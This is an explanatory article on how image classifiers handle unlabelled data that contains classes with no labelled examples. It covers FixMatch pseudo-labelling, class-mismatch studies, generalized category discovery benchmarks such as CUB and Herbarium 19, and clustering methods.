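# What models learn from unlabelled data containing categories the designers never specified

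## Labelled classes, unlabelled data and the classes nobody named

Engineers often train an image classifier on a small set of labelled photographs and a much larger set of unlabelled ones. Labelling takes time and expertise, while unlabelled pictures are easy to collect, and usually nobody has checked what they show. For example, an ornithologist might have 1,500 bird photographs labelled with the names of 100 species, and 4,500 more without labels. About a third of the unlabelled photographs show the same 100 species, and the rest show 100 other species that appear in none of the labelled photographs. Some training methods assign the birds of these other species to the 100 named ones, while others sort them into new groups, which may or may not coincide with species.

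A *known class* has some labelled training examples. A *novel class* occurs in the unlabelled data but has no labelled examples. Papers also use "old" or "seen" for known classes and "new" or "unseen" for novel ones.

### Classifiers, representations and clusters

A classifier takes an input, here a photograph, and returns one class from a list fixed in advance. A neural network does so by computing one score per class, which can be any real number, and passing the scores through the softmax function. For $K$ classes with scores $s_1, \dots, s_K$, the probability of class $k$ is

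$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j}}$$

The exponentials make every value positive, and the division makes the values add up to 1. Training on labelled pictures adjusts the network to raise the probability of the correct class.

A classifier with 100 outputs, one for each species, assigns them probabilities that always add up to 1, whatever the picture shows. A bird of a 101st species is therefore classified as one of the 100, sometimes with high confidence. *Novel Class Discovery* (Troisemaine, Lemaire and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a network trained on parrots and cats, which would classify a tiger as one or the other.

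Before computing scores, the network turns the photograph into a vector, typically a list of several hundred numbers. A network's vectors for its inputs are its *representation*, and in a useful representation similar inputs have vectors that are close together. The *backbone* is the part of the network that produces the vector, which the *head* then turns into an answer. *Battle of the Backbones* (2023), a large comparison of vision models, describes this division as the dominant design in computer vision. Practitioners commonly take a backbone that someone else has pretrained on a large image collection and adjust it to their own task.

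Experiments on novel classes usually use a vision transformer as the backbone, a network that cuts an image into patches and relates the patches to one another. It is pretrained with a method called DINO on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million pictures, without the ImageNet labels. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021), which introduced DINO, found that the resulting vectors work particularly well for nearest-neighbour classification, where a picture receives the class of the labelled pictures whose vectors are closest to its own. This suggests that pictures of the same class already have similar vectors before anyone names the class.

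Clustering divides a set of vectors into groups without using labels. The standard method, k-means, requires the user to choose the number of groups, $k$. It places $k$ centres among the vectors, assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its assigned vectors, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. The output is a group number for each picture, but the numbers have no inherent meaning. Group 17 may turn out to be the kingfishers, or the birds photographed against water.

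### Four tasks

Researchers have set four tasks with data of this kind. The notation below follows *Generalized Category Discovery* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2022). The labelled set $D_L$ consists of pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ of an image and its class. The unlabelled set $D_U$ consists of images whose true classes are hidden from the model during training. $Y_L$ is the set of classes in $D_L$, and $Y_U$ is the set of classes in $D_U$. The novel classes, $Y_U \setminus Y_L$, are those that occur in $D_U$ but not in $D_L$.

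Ordinary semi-supervised learning assumes that the unlabelled data contain the same classes as the labelled data ($Y_U = Y_L$). The unlabelled pictures are used only to improve the boundaries between known classes, by showing where the data are dense and where there are gaps for a boundary to run through. Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018) point out in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* that researchers normally test such methods by taking a fully labelled dataset and discarding most of the labels. This ensures that both sets contain the same classes, which nobody can guarantee for pictures gathered in the wild.

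Class mismatch occurs when the guarantee fails. Oliver and colleagues imagine someone who wants to tell ten faces apart, has only a few pictures of each, and adds a large pool of photographs of random people. Hardly any of the added pictures will show one of the ten. The task is still to name the known classes correctly, and the novel classes matter only as a source of interference. In Oliver and colleagues' tests, they could lower accuracy substantially. Later methods, known as open-set semi-supervised learning, try to limit this interference. Some isolate the pictures of unknown classes, while others, such as IOMatch, pool them into one additional class, according to the review in *Hub for Outliers, Spokes for Inliers* (2026). In the bird collection, a pooling method would put all 100 unnamed species into a single class.

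Novel class discovery aims to find the unnamed classes. The unlabelled pool contains only novel classes, so $Y_L \cap Y_U = \varnothing$, and the methods rely on knowing this. The model must divide $D_U$ into groups, one for each novel class. Labels on other classes still help, because clustering alone is ambiguous. Han, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2019), in *Learning to Discover Novel Visual Categories via Deep Transfer Clustering*, note that one could equally well group the same objects by colour, size or shape. On their account, the model learns from the labelled data what makes a good class in general, which narrows down how it should group the unlabelled data.

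Generalized category discovery drops the assumption that every unlabelled picture belongs to a novel class. Vaze and colleagues require $Y_L \subset Y_U$, meaning the pool holds all the known classes and some novel ones. In their survey *Category Discovery*, He, Liu and Han (2025) require only that the two class sets overlap. The model must assign each unlabelled picture to a known class or a new group. The ornithologist's collection is an example of this task, but also of class mismatch. The two tasks can use the same data, but they differ in whether the model can put pictures from novel classes into groups of their own and whether anyone scores how it handles those pictures.

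| Task | Class sets | Contents of the unlabelled pool | Required output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-supervised learning | $Y_U = Y_L$ | Known classes only | A known class for each image |
| Class mismatch | $Y_U \not\subseteq Y_L$ | Novel classes, with or without known ones | A known class for each image |
| Novel class discovery | $Y_L \cap Y_U = \varnothing$ | Novel classes only | A group for each unlabelled image |
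| Generalized category discovery | $Y_L \subset Y_U$ | Known and novel classes | A known class or a new group for each unlabelled image |

The two discovery tasks arose partly from the mismatch problem. In 2018, Oliver and colleagues published their mismatch tests, and Yen-Chang Hsu and colleagues trained a network on labelled classes to predict whether two images belong together, then used its predictions to cluster classes without labels. Troisemaine and colleagues consider this the first solution to novel class discovery. Han and colleagues followed in 2019 with deep transfer clustering, which learns a representation from the labelled classes and then refines it and the clusters jointly on the unlabelled ones. They cited the 2018 mismatch results as a reason why semi-supervised methods were unsuitable. Vaze and colleagues introduced generalized category discovery in 2022, while Kaidi Cao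 and colleagues independently proposed open-world semi-supervised learning, which He and colleagues regard as an equivalent task. By 2025 the survey compared 35 methods for it.

### How a benchmark hides its classes

Nearly all of these experiments start from a dataset in which every image has a label. For generalized category discovery, Vaze and colleagues take the training images, choose half of the classes as known, and keep the labels on half of the images in those classes. These labelled images form $D_L$. The remaining images of the known classes and all images of the other classes form $D_U$. For CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 everyday classes, they instead treat 80 classes as known, following a convention from novel class discovery.

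CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so the 80 known classes supply 40,000 images, of which 20,000 keep their labels. The other 20,000 join 10,000 images of the 20 novel classes in an unlabelled pool of 30,000, two thirds of it from known classes. Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011) published CUB, a collection of 11,788 images of 200 bird species, in *Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB-200-2011)*. Its benchmark version has about 1,500 labelled images of 100 species and 4,500 unlabelled images of all 200. About two thirds of the unlabelled images show novel species, the reverse of the proportions in CIFAR-100. The ornithologist's figures above come from this split, which leaves roughly 15 labelled images per known species.

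Herbarium 19 uses scans of dried plants from 683 species in one family of flowering plants, which Tan, Liu and colleagues (2019) assembled in *The Herbarium Challenge 2019 Dataset*. It is harder because some species have more than a hundred specimens and others fewer than 20, different species can look almost alike, and specimens of a single species can change colour as they age. The benchmark has about 8,900 labelled images of 341 species and 25,400 unlabelled images of all 683.

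Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Mismapping in Generalized Category Discovery*, still used these splits in October 2026, which allows some comparison across the years. He and colleagues found several methods that used other splits or backbones, and re-ran one of them under the common conditions before including it in their comparison. The benchmarks are also easier than a real pile of unsorted photographs, because experimenters usually give the model the total number of classes, and most score it on the same unlabelled images that it saw during training.

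People had already named the novel classes in these benchmarks, which are novel only in that the experimenters withheld their labels from the model. Botanists at the New York Botanical Garden, for example, identified every specimen in Herbarium 19. Tan and colleagues mention an estimated 80,000 plant species that still await discovery, but none of these can be a class in their dataset, because each class is a name that a botanist has assigned. The benchmarks therefore test whether a model recovers divisions that people have already drawn, and a model that split one named species into two real but unrecognised ones would lose points.

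*TerraIncognita* (Chiranjeevi, Zaremehrjerdi and Deng, 2025) comes closer to real discovery by using photographs of rare and possibly undescribed insects from little-explored regions. But in its test, a general-purpose model that accepts images has to abstain from naming an insect that belongs to none of the species it can recognize, which is easier than sorting a thousand unfamiliar insects into species. Discovery accuracy on the novel species ranged from 55 to 88 percent.

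Pretraining can also expose a model to classes that are supposed to be hidden from it. The official CUB page warns that some of the bird images also occur in ImageNet, on which most of the backbones were trained. *Exclusive Style Removal for Cross Domain Novel Class Discovery* (2024) objects to backbones pretrained with ImageNet labels, and to CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, because the supposedly novel classes may have appeared there with their names. The objection applies less to DINO, which may have been trained on pictures of a "novel" species but never on its name. Vaze and colleagues chose DINO over weights trained with labels because those would conflict with their assumption that the labelled set is limited.

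It is hard to say how much the overlap matters. *Cross-domain Open-world Discovery* (2024) reports a comparison with a backbone pretrained without the ImageNet classes that resembled the novel ones, such as "folding chair" and "rocking chair" where the novel class was a desk chair. Scores on a dataset of office objects changed only marginally, and even that change might be due to the smaller number of pretraining images. The result is mildly reassuring for office objects, but it is less clear that it carries over to 200 species of bird, where the differences between classes are much finer.

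### Clustering accuracy

Since group numbers have no meaning of their own, an experimenter has to pair groups with classes before counting correct answers. Let $M$ be the number of images in $D_U$, $n_{g,c}$ the number of images of true class $c$ that the model put into group $g$, and $p$ a one-to-one pairing that gives each group $g$ a class $p(g)$. Clustering accuracy is the share of correct answers under the most favourable pairing:

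$$\mathrm{ACC} = \frac{1}{M} \, \max_{p} \sum_{g} n_{g,\,p(g)}$$

The sum counts the images whose group is paired with their true class. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying every possible pairing.

Vaze and colleagues illustrate the measure with four images whose true classes are 1, 1, 2, 2 and which a model puts into groups 2, 2, 1, 1. If the group numbers are read as class numbers, every answer is wrong. Pairing group 2 with class 1 and group 1 with class 2 makes all four correct, so the accuracy is 100 percent, as it should be if the numbers are arbitrary. If output 1 already stood for a known class, the same swap would count real errors as successes. If the model had instead produced 2, 1, 1, 1, the swapped pairing would get three images right and the literal one would get one, so the accuracy would be 75 percent.

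With two groups and two classes, the score cannot fall below 50 percent, because each image is correct under exactly one of the two pairings. With $K$ groups and $K$ classes the floor is $1/K$, which is 1 percent for CIFAR-100 and 0.5 percent for CUB, which has 200 species. An accuracy of 35 percent on CUB is therefore far above chance.

Papers on generalized category discovery usually report accuracy separately for all unlabelled images, those from known classes and those from novel classes. Vaze and colleagues match clusters to classes once, using all the unlabelled images, and then compute the three accuracies. The overall accuracy is an average weighted by the number of images, so known classes count for more in CIFAR-100 and novel classes count for more in CUB.

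Vaze and colleagues ran plain k-means on vectors from the DINO vision transformer, with no labels and no further training, and obtained an overall accuracy of 52.0 percent on CIFAR-100, 34.3 percent on CUB and 12.9 percent on Herbarium 19. A good part of what looks like discovery on CIFAR-100 was therefore already present in the representation. With ResNet-50, an older type of backbone also pretrained with DINO, k-means reached only 34.0 percent on CIFAR-100, but its 12.1 percent on Herbarium 19 was less than one point below the vision transformer's score.

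## Training a classifier that has no place for the new classes

When a classifier has outputs only for the known classes, the training method can either assign an unlabelled picture to one of those classes or leave it out of training. How the method chooses determines what happens to pictures from the novel classes.

### One FixMatch training step

*FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) combined two older ideas, pseudo-labelling and consistency training, into a method that many later ones modify. Pseudo-labelling uses the network's own prediction on an unlabelled image as the training target for that image. Consistency training pushes the network to give the same answer for differently altered copies of one image.

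A FixMatch step uses 64 labelled and 448 unlabelled images. The network learns from the labelled ones in the ordinary way. For each unlabelled image, the program first makes a weakly altered copy, flipping the image horizontally half of the time and shifting it by up to 12.5 percent. The network computes class probabilities for this copy. If the largest is at least 0.95, that class becomes the pseudo-label, and otherwise the image has no effect in this step. The program then makes a strongly altered copy, with heavy random distortions and a blanked-out patch, and training pushes the network to give this copy the pseudo-label too. The full loss is

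$$\ell = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} H\big(p_b,\, p_m(y \mid \alpha(x_b))\big) \;+\; \lambda_u\, \frac{1}{\mu B}\sum_{b=1}^{\mu B} \mathbb{1}\big(\max(q_b) \ge \tau\big)\, H\big(\hat{q}_b,\, p_m(y \mid \mathcal{A}(u_b))\big)$$

The first sum runs over the $B = 64$ labelled images $x_b$ with labels $p_b$, and the second over the $\mu B = 448$ unlabelled images $u_b$. The functions $\alpha$ and $\mathcal{A}$ make the weak and strong alterations, and $p_m$ stands for the network's probabilities. For an unlabelled image, $q_b$ is the prediction on the weak copy and $\hat{q}_b$ is the pseudo-label. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the prediction reaches the threshold $\tau = 0.95$ and 0 otherwise. $H$ is the cross-entropy, which here is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives the target class. The weight $\lambda_u$ was 1 in most of the experiments.

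This works very well when the pool holds only known classes. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in six animal and four vehicle classes, Sohn and colleagues reached 94.93 percent accuracy with 250 labels and 88.61 percent with 40.

Now suppose that the labels cover only the six animals and the pool contains a truck. If the network computes a score of 6 for "horse" and 1 for each of the other five animals, the softmax function gives

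$$p_{\text{horse}} = \frac{e^6}{e^6 + 5e^1} = \frac{403.4}{403.4 + 13.6} = 0.967$$

The truck image passes the confidence threshold, so the network is trained to label a distorted copy of it "horse". If the network gives that copy a probability of 0.6 for "horse", the loss is $-\ln 0.6 = 0.51$, and the training step adjusts the network to raise that probability. An image can pass the threshold even when all its scores are low. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so a score of −4 for "horse" and −9 for each of the other classes also gives "horse" a probability of 0.967. With six classes, a lead of about 4.6 over each of the others is enough to pass. High confidence therefore means that "horse" fits the image much better than the other five animals do, though it may still fit badly.

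Training on labelled images of horses and dogs corrects the network when it confuses the two, but there are no labelled trucks to correct it when it assigns a truck to one of the known classes. *Diversify and Conquer* (Kong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as confirmation bias, in which an early confident error becomes a training target and so recurs.

Han, Ye and Zhan (2023) observed the absorption directly in *On Pseudo-Labeling for Class-Mismatch Semi-Supervised Learning*. They trained a classifier on 400 labelled images of each CIFAR-10 animal, then used plain pseudo-labelling, without FixMatch's two copies. At the start, the classifier spread the unlabelled animals evenly over its six classes but assigned most of the vehicles to only a few. Training made this imbalance worse. When the unlabelled pool contained only vehicles, the trained classifier put nearly all test images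 from all four vehicle classes in a single animal class, along with many images of the other five animals.

The labels alone do not determine which known class a model assigns to a novel image. Kong and colleagues trained several models from the same initial weights and the same labels, but gave each a different set of 20,000 unlabelled images, half of them from novel classes. The models largely agreed about images of known classes but often disagreed about the novel ones.

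### Does the harm come from the novel images?

In a mismatch test published in 2018, Oliver and colleagues used the same six animals as known classes, again with 400 labels each. They drew the unlabelled images from four classes and varied how many of the four were among the labelled animals. They tested methods that preceded FixMatch, including pseudo-labelling. When the pool contained mismatched classes, the network could be less accurate than if it had been trained without any unlabelled data. They did not re-tune the methods' settings for the mismatched pools, and noted that doing so might narrow the gap.

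Many later researchers assumed this harm and built methods to detect and suppress novel-class images. He, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating the Impact of Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data on Semi-Supervised Learning Model*, objected that the usual test does not separate the effect of adding novel-class images from the effect of removing known-class ones. If the size of the unlabelled pool is fixed, every novel-class image replaces a known-class one. Accuracy may then fall because the classifier has fewer useful images, even if the novel-class images themselves do no harm.

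They therefore kept the known-class images in the pool fixed and added up to 25,000 images of other classes. The known classes were the first five in CIFAR-10 (airplane, automobile, bird, cat and deer), with 100 labels in total, and the added images came from the other five. The table gives average percentage accuracy on the known classes over three runs.

| Method | No novel images | 5,000 novel images | 25,000 novel images |
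|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 61.7 | 61.7 | 61.7 |
| FixMatch | 61.2 | 54.7 | 36.5 |
| FreeMatch | 76.0 | 72.3 | 44.0 |
| FlexMatch | 77.0 | 71.7 | 63.8 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 67.7 | 66.8 | 65.4 |
| OpenMatch | 71.3 | 60.6 | 47.3 |
| MTCF | 77.2 | 74.3 | 69.2 |
| UASD | 61.8 | 61.9 | 61.8 |

FreeMatch and FlexMatch replace FixMatch's fixed threshold with ones that adapt during training. OpenMatch, MTCF and UASD are designed to limit the influence of novel classes.

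He, Dong and colleagues also ran an experiment that can be used to check their objection, in which they fixed the novel images and varied the known-class ones. Its results with 5,000 known-class images almost exactly match the middle column above, which suggests that the pool there held 5,000 images of each kind. FlexMatch fell from 77.0 to 71.7 percent when the novel images were added, and to 62.6 percent when the known-class images were then removed. A test of the older type would have swapped 5,000 known-class images for 5,000 novel ones, and the whole drop of 14.4 points would have been attributed to the novel classes, although nearly two thirds of it comes from the missing known-class images. The proportions are similar for FixMatch and MTCF. The objection is therefore right about the size of the effect, but the novel classes still account for about a third of the loss.

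Whether that loss counts as harm depends on the alternative. If the novel images could be removed, the alternative is a clean pool. Compared with that, a pool containing 25,000 novel images lowered accuracy for 13 of the 15 methods tested, and only UASD and a method called ICT held steady. Someone who cannot clean the pool can only use it as it is or train on the labelled data alone. Nine of the 15 methods still did better with the pool than with labels alone, though ICT and UASD did so by less than half a point. MTCF lost 8 points to the novel images but was still 7.5 points better than with labels alone, while FixMatch was 25 points worse than with labels alone.

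He, Dong and colleagues conclude that novel classes do not necessarily impair performance and can even improve it. UASD is weak support for the first claim, because it is "robust" at 61.8 percent only in the sense that it gains almost nothing from the pool, even when the pool is clean. Their main measure of robustness is the slope of a line fitted through the accuracies as novel images are added, so a method that made no use of the pool would get a perfect slope of zero. On CIFAR-100 they count MTCF as robust because its accuracy falls only from 24.8 to 22.2 percent, but training on the labelled images alone gave 42.2 percent. Plain pseudo-labelling on CIFAR-10 is a better example, since it gained 6 points from the clean pool and kept 3.7 of them when the pool included 25,000 novel images.

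The second claim rests partly on FixMatch. Adding 5,000 trucks raised its accuracy from 61.2 to 71.0 percent, while adding 5,000 frogs lowered it to 50.4 percent. But even with a clean pool, FixMatch had failed to beat training on the labels alone. This is surprising because Sohn and colleagues reached 88.61 percent with 40 labels on all ten classes, though the much smaller pool and different network may explain some of the difference. Some of the gain from trucks may therefore come from fixing a method that was working badly, and it is unclear whether a well-tuned FixMatch would also benefit.

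The runs in which the unlabelled pool contained only novel-class images provide better evidence. MTCF still reached 68.9 percent and another method, MixMatch, reached 67.8 percent, compared with 61.7 percent from training on the labels alone. Part of MixMatch's gain may come from blending labelled images into new training examples. Still, the result suggests that images of the wrong classes can help a network learn something useful when it has only about 20 labels per class.

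Han, Ye and Zhan found the opposite with 400 labels per class. Their classifier scored 76.2 percent when trained on labelled images alone, and 74.0 percent when it also used pseudo-labelling on a pool of 20,000 unlabelled vehicle images. The drop cannot be due to vehicles replacing unlabelled images of the known classes, which were animals, because the labels-only classifier had no unlabelled animal images either. The 2018 warning that a mismatched pool can be worse than none therefore holds despite that objection, at least for some methods and numbers of labels.

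The older design is also useful, as He, Dong and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix. People who collect a pool of a certain size usually do not know how much of it is novel, and they need to know how well a method handles the mix they have. The effect also varies between datasets. On the CUB birds, FlexMatch fell from 52.9 to 41.3 percent as novel species joined the pool, while FixMatch fell only from 50.0 to 49.4 percent.

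### Absorption that accuracy does not reveal

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *C-Score*, also kept the known-class pool constant, but they measured where the predictions went as well as accuracy. The known classes were all ten in CIFAR-10, with 40 labels and 50,000 unlabelled images. They added up to 50,000 images from another source, such as the everyday objects of CIFAR-100, photographed house numbers (SVHN), handwritten digits (MNIST) or random noise. They did about 620 training runs with four methods.

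Their class concentration index starts from the average probability that the network gives to each class over a batch of $N$ unlabelled images:

$$\bar{p}_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p(c \mid u_i), \qquad \mathrm{CCI} = \sum_{c=1}^{K} \bar{p}_c \,\log\frac{\bar{p}_c}{1/K}$$

The index is 0 when the predictions spread evenly over the $K$ classes. It reaches its maximum, $\log K$ (about 2.3 for ten classes), when every prediction goes to the same class with full confidence.

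When 50,000 house-number images were added to the pool, FixMatch's accuracy fell from 71.3 to 70.5 percent, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs, but the index rose from 0.143 to 0.552. An index of 0.143 would result if one class received 29 percent of the probability and the other nine shared the rest equally. With the rest still shared equally, that class would need about 52 percent to give an index of 0.552. House numbers now made up half the pool, so one would expect this rise if most of them fell into a few classes while the ordinary photographs stayed spread across the classes.

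Chen and colleagues interpret the rise as hidden degradation, which seems too strong. The index covers the whole unlabelled batch, and a classifier with ten outputs has to distribute its probability for the house numbers among those ten. A higher index is good evidence of absorption, but it does not show that the classifier has become worse at the known classes. The problem was also sometimes visible in accuracy, which fell 9.8 points for FlexMatch with the same house numbers.

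FlexMatch lost even more when the added images came from CIFAR-100, falling 14.9 points from 79.2 percent with a clean pool to 64.3 percent. The experiment had no labels-only baseline, but 64.3 percent is probably still far better than training on the labels alone would give. For comparison, Kong and colleagues obtained 26.8 percent from labels alone on the six CIFAR-10 animals, with five labels per class.

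The design also varies how much the network trains on known classes. Every training step used 448 unlabelled images, whatever the pool contained, and the number of steps was fixed. When half the pool was novel, only about 224 of the images in each step showed known classes, so the network trained on each known-class image about half as often. This dilution may account for some of the loss, but it cannot explain why some sources did more damage than others, because it is the same for every source with an equal share of the pool.

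### Whether similar or dissimilar classes do more damage

Chen and colleagues found that images resembling the known classes lowered accuracy the most. He, Dong and colleagues reported the reverse for most methods, with images of handwritten digits usually lowering accuracy more than images of another CIFAR-10 class. The table shows results, in percent, for the three methods that both groups tested. The ranges cover five runs in which He, Dong and colleagues added 5,000 images of a single class or digit. The figures from Chen and colleagues are for 50,000 added images.

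| Method | He, Dong and colleagues: other CIFAR-10 classes | He, Dong and colleagues: MNIST digits | Chen and colleagues: CIFAR-100 | Chen and colleagues: MNIST digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 50.4–71.0 | 68.9–70.4 | 62.5 | 67.8 |
| FlexMatch | 64.0–68.2 | 58.6–61.9 | 64.3 | 70.5 |
| SoftMatch | 65.4–72.5 | 63.9–65.0 | 60.0 | 68.3 |

The two studies broadly agree about FixMatch. Digits reduced accuracy less than similar images did in most runs, and small numbers of unrelated images were even associated with higher accuracy. In Chen and colleagues' tests, FixMatch's accuracy rose from 71.3 to 75.9 percent when digits made up a tenth of the pool, although results varied by several points between runs. The studies disagree mainly about FlexMatch and about SoftMatch, which weights pseudo-labels by confidence.

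Neither group offers a convincing explanation. He, Dong and colleagues argue that novel classes disturb training less when they are more similar to the known ones, but their own FixMatch results are an exception. Chen and colleagues suggest that the confidence threshold keeps out clearly unrelated images, such as close-ups of textures. But in their own measurements, the textures passed the threshold more often than the CIFAR-100 images did. For most sources, novel images passed only 0.02 to 0.04 times as often as known-class images, which means few novel images of any kind got through.

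The FixMatch pattern more plausibly comes from what the network learns from the images that do pass. A network that learns to call a wolf a dog has to change what it classifies as a dog, whereas learning to call a handwritten 7 a dog may have little effect on how it classifies photographs of animals. Neither study tests this explanation, and it would not account for the opposite results for FlexMatch.

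The two studies differ in several ways that might explain their different results. Chen and colleagues used 40 labels for ten classes and 50,000 known-class images in the pool, while He, Dong and colleagues used 100 labels for five classes and probably about 5,000 known-class images. The studies also used different networks. The number of digits does not seem to be the cause, since He, Dong and colleagues found much the same FlexMatch accuracy, 61.4 percent, when they mixed in five digits instead of one. Nobody has yet varied the other factors one at a time, so a general rule about similar and dissimilar classes would be premature.

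### Filtering and down-weighting

*Robust Semi-Supervised Learning in Open Environments* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2024) divides the defences into those that remove suspected novel images, those that give them less weight and those that use them in some other way. It also sets a minimum standard that a method should never do worse than training on the labelled data alone.

The filtering methods differ mainly in how they identify a novel image. UASD averages the predictions from earlier rounds of training and discards images whose average prediction has too little confidence. MTCF scores every unlabelled image by how likely it is to be novel, and alternates between updating the scores and updating the network. OpenMatch adds to FixMatch a yes-or-no classifier for each known class, so an image can get a "no" from all of them.

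Such filters can reduce accuracy more than the images they are meant to remove. Kong and colleagues compared them on the six CIFAR-10 animals, with all the remaining training images in the unlabelled pool, about two fifths of them vehicles. With five labels per animal, FixMatch with no such filter reached 85.6 percent accuracy, while OpenMatch reached 47.3 percent and MTCF 42.3 percent. With 25 labels per animal, OpenMatch reached 61.8 percent and FixMatch 92.4 percent. Kong and colleagues attribute this to over-rejection. A detector trained on five labelled horses has low confidence on most other horses as well as on trucks, so it discards both, and the classifier loses most of the useful images.

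The methods' rankings also carry over poorly between studies. MTCF was the best method in He, Dong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests but among the worst in Kong and colleagues' comparison. FixMatch did badly in the first study but well in the second, where nearly 30,000 known-class images in the pool may have protected it. Kong and colleagues also report the best accuracy reached at any point in training, but someone without a large labelled test set could not identify that point.

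Their own method, DAC, makes use of the disagreement between models described earlier. It trains ten heads on one shared backbone and encourages them to differ in their predictions. If the heads agree on an image, it probably belongs to a known class. If they disagree, DAC reduces the weight of the image in the loss instead of removing it:

$$\omega(u) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \ge \tau_{\text{open}} \\ (s/\tau_{\text{open}})^{1.5} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

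Here $s$ is a running score from 0 to 1 for agreement, and $\tau_{\text{open}}$ is a cut-off that the method computes from all the scores. An image with half the required agreement keeps about 35 percent of its weight, so a misjudged horse image still contributes. DAC reached 89.7 percent with five labels per animal, compared with 90.1 percent for the pooling method IOMatch.

Lower weights do not solve the problem by themselves. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the accuracy of DS3L, a down-weighting method, fell from 72.5 to 61.6 percent with CIFAR-100 images in the pool, a slightly larger drop than FixMatch's. Han, Ye and Zhan point out that a method of this type still trains the model to assign novel images to known classes, only less strongly. When they filled the pool entirely with novel classes from a 100-class subset of ImageNet, training on the labelled data alone gave 48.1 percent accuracy.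 Every method they tested there, including their own, scored slightly lower and so failed by Guo and colleagues' standard.

Recent work tries to replace softmax confidence as the test for novelty. *Hub for Outliers, Spokes for Inliers* uses a classifier that computes a non-negative amount of evidence $e_c$ for each of the $C$ known classes and defines uncertainty as

$$u = \frac{C}{\sum_{c=1}^{C} (e_c + 1)}$$

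With six animal classes and no evidence for any, the uncertainty is 1. With 100 units of evidence for "horse" and none for the others, it falls to 6/106, or about 0.06. A truck that looks slightly like a horse, and even less like the other animals, can therefore still have high uncertainty, whereas softmax could give "horse" a high probability. Training moves the vectors of uncertain images towards a central region away from the known classes. The improvement over earlier methods was at most 3.25 percent.

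In *Semi-Supervised Hierarchical Open-Set Classification*, Wallin, Kahl and Hammarstrand (2026) instead place a picture from an unknown class in the most fitting broader category, so an unfamiliar sparrow might be labelled a songbird. This keeps some of the information a filter would discard, but someone has to supply the hierarchy of categories.

### Outputs for the novel classes

Han, Ye and Zhan also tested which label would be best for novel images if one already knew which images were novel. They compared four treatments on pools containing only novel classes. The table gives the percentage accuracy on the known classes.

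| Treatment of the novel images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard them | 76.2 | 58.7 | 48.1 |
| Assign each novel class to its own known class | 76.0 | 50.5 | 45.6 |
| Put them all in one extra class | 78.0 | 58.8 | 49.6 |
| Give each novel class its own output, with true labels | 79.3 | 63.9 | 56.0 |

The second treatment is a form of absorption that assigns each novel class to a single known class, so all trucks go into one animal class and all ships into another. This avoids putting all the novel images in the same class, and the table shows the best of ten random assignments, but it still did worse than discarding the images. Giving each novel class its own output worked best on every dataset. Han, Ye and Zhan suggest that the network then learns distinctions from the novel classes that also help with the known ones. For example, a network that learns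 to tell airplanes from trucks may learn to look for wings, which also separate birds from dogs.

A real unlabelled pool has no true labels for novel classes, so the researchers' own method used clustering to assign low-confidence images to extra outputs. It also limited the number of pseudo-labels so that each known class received the same number. When the CIFAR-10 pool contained only vehicles, accuracy on the animals was 77.3 percent with one extra output and 78.5 percent with four, compared with 76.2 percent from training on labelled data alone.

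He, Dong and colleagues tested ORCA and SORL, two methods that create new groups alongside the known classes, on CIFAR-10 with 100 labels. Unlike FixMatch and FreeMatch, which had collapsed as novel images were added, both methods improved. As the number of novel images rose from 5,000 to 25,000, accuracy on the known classes increased from 51.2 to 68.2 percent for ORCA and from 50.2 to 72.9 percent for SORL. Accuracy on the novel classes increased from 63.1 to 75.0 percent for ORCA and from 70.9 to 88.8 percent for SORL.

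Every run included novel images, so the figures show only that results were better with many novel images than with few. With 5,000 novel images, both methods did worse on the known classes than the 61.7 percent achieved by training on labelled data alone. With 25,000, SORL beat all 15 methods in the earlier comparison, the best of which was MTCF at 69.2 percent.

Han, Ye and Zhan's results for ORCA on the ImageNet subset show a similar trend, even though novel-class images replaced known-class ones in their fixed-size pool. ORCA's accuracy on the known classes was 41.6 percent when the pool contained no novel classes and 47.1 percent when they made up three quarters of it. When the pool has no novel classes, ORCA may assign known-class images to the outputs it reserves for novel ones. But on CIFAR-100 its accuracy fell to 44.0 percent when the whole pool was novel, far below the 58.7 percent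 from labels alone.

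## How a model sorts unlabelled examples into new classes

A model needs groups or outputs beyond those for the known classes to keep new classes separate. Discovery methods add these, then assign examples to them without any labelled examples of the new classes. Many current methods borrow from three earlier designs: deep transfer clustering, the original baseline for generalized category discovery, and SimGCD.

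### Deep transfer clustering

Han and colleagues designed their method for unlabelled pools that contain only novel classes. It takes the labelled images, the unlabelled images and the number of new classes, $K$. They first train the network to name the known classes, which on CIFAR-10 included cats and deer. They then discard the final layer, which does the naming, and keep the part that computes the vectors. A network that has learned to ignore the background when it names cats and deer may also ignore it for new classes such as dogs and horses.

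Next, the program computes vectors for the unlabelled images, compresses each one to $K$ numbers and runs k-means to find $K$ starting centres. Each image $i$ gets a probability of belonging to each group $k$, which falls with the distance between its vector $z_i$ and the centre $\mu_k$:

$$p(k \mid i) \propto \left(1 + \frac{\lVert z_i - \mu_k \rVert^2}{\alpha}\right)^{-\frac{\alpha+1}{2}}$$

The constant $\alpha$ controls how quickly the probability falls. From these probabilities the program computes a training target:

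$$q(k \mid i) \propto \frac{p(k \mid i)^2}{\sum_{j} p(k \mid j)}$$

Squaring the probabilities raises the target for the more likely group, but dividing by each group's total membership raises the targets for small groups. Suppose an image belongs to group A with probability 0.6 and to group B with probability 0.4. If the groups are equally large, the target for A is 0.69, so training raises the probability of A. If A is three times as large as B, the target for A is 0.43, so training raises the probability of B instead.

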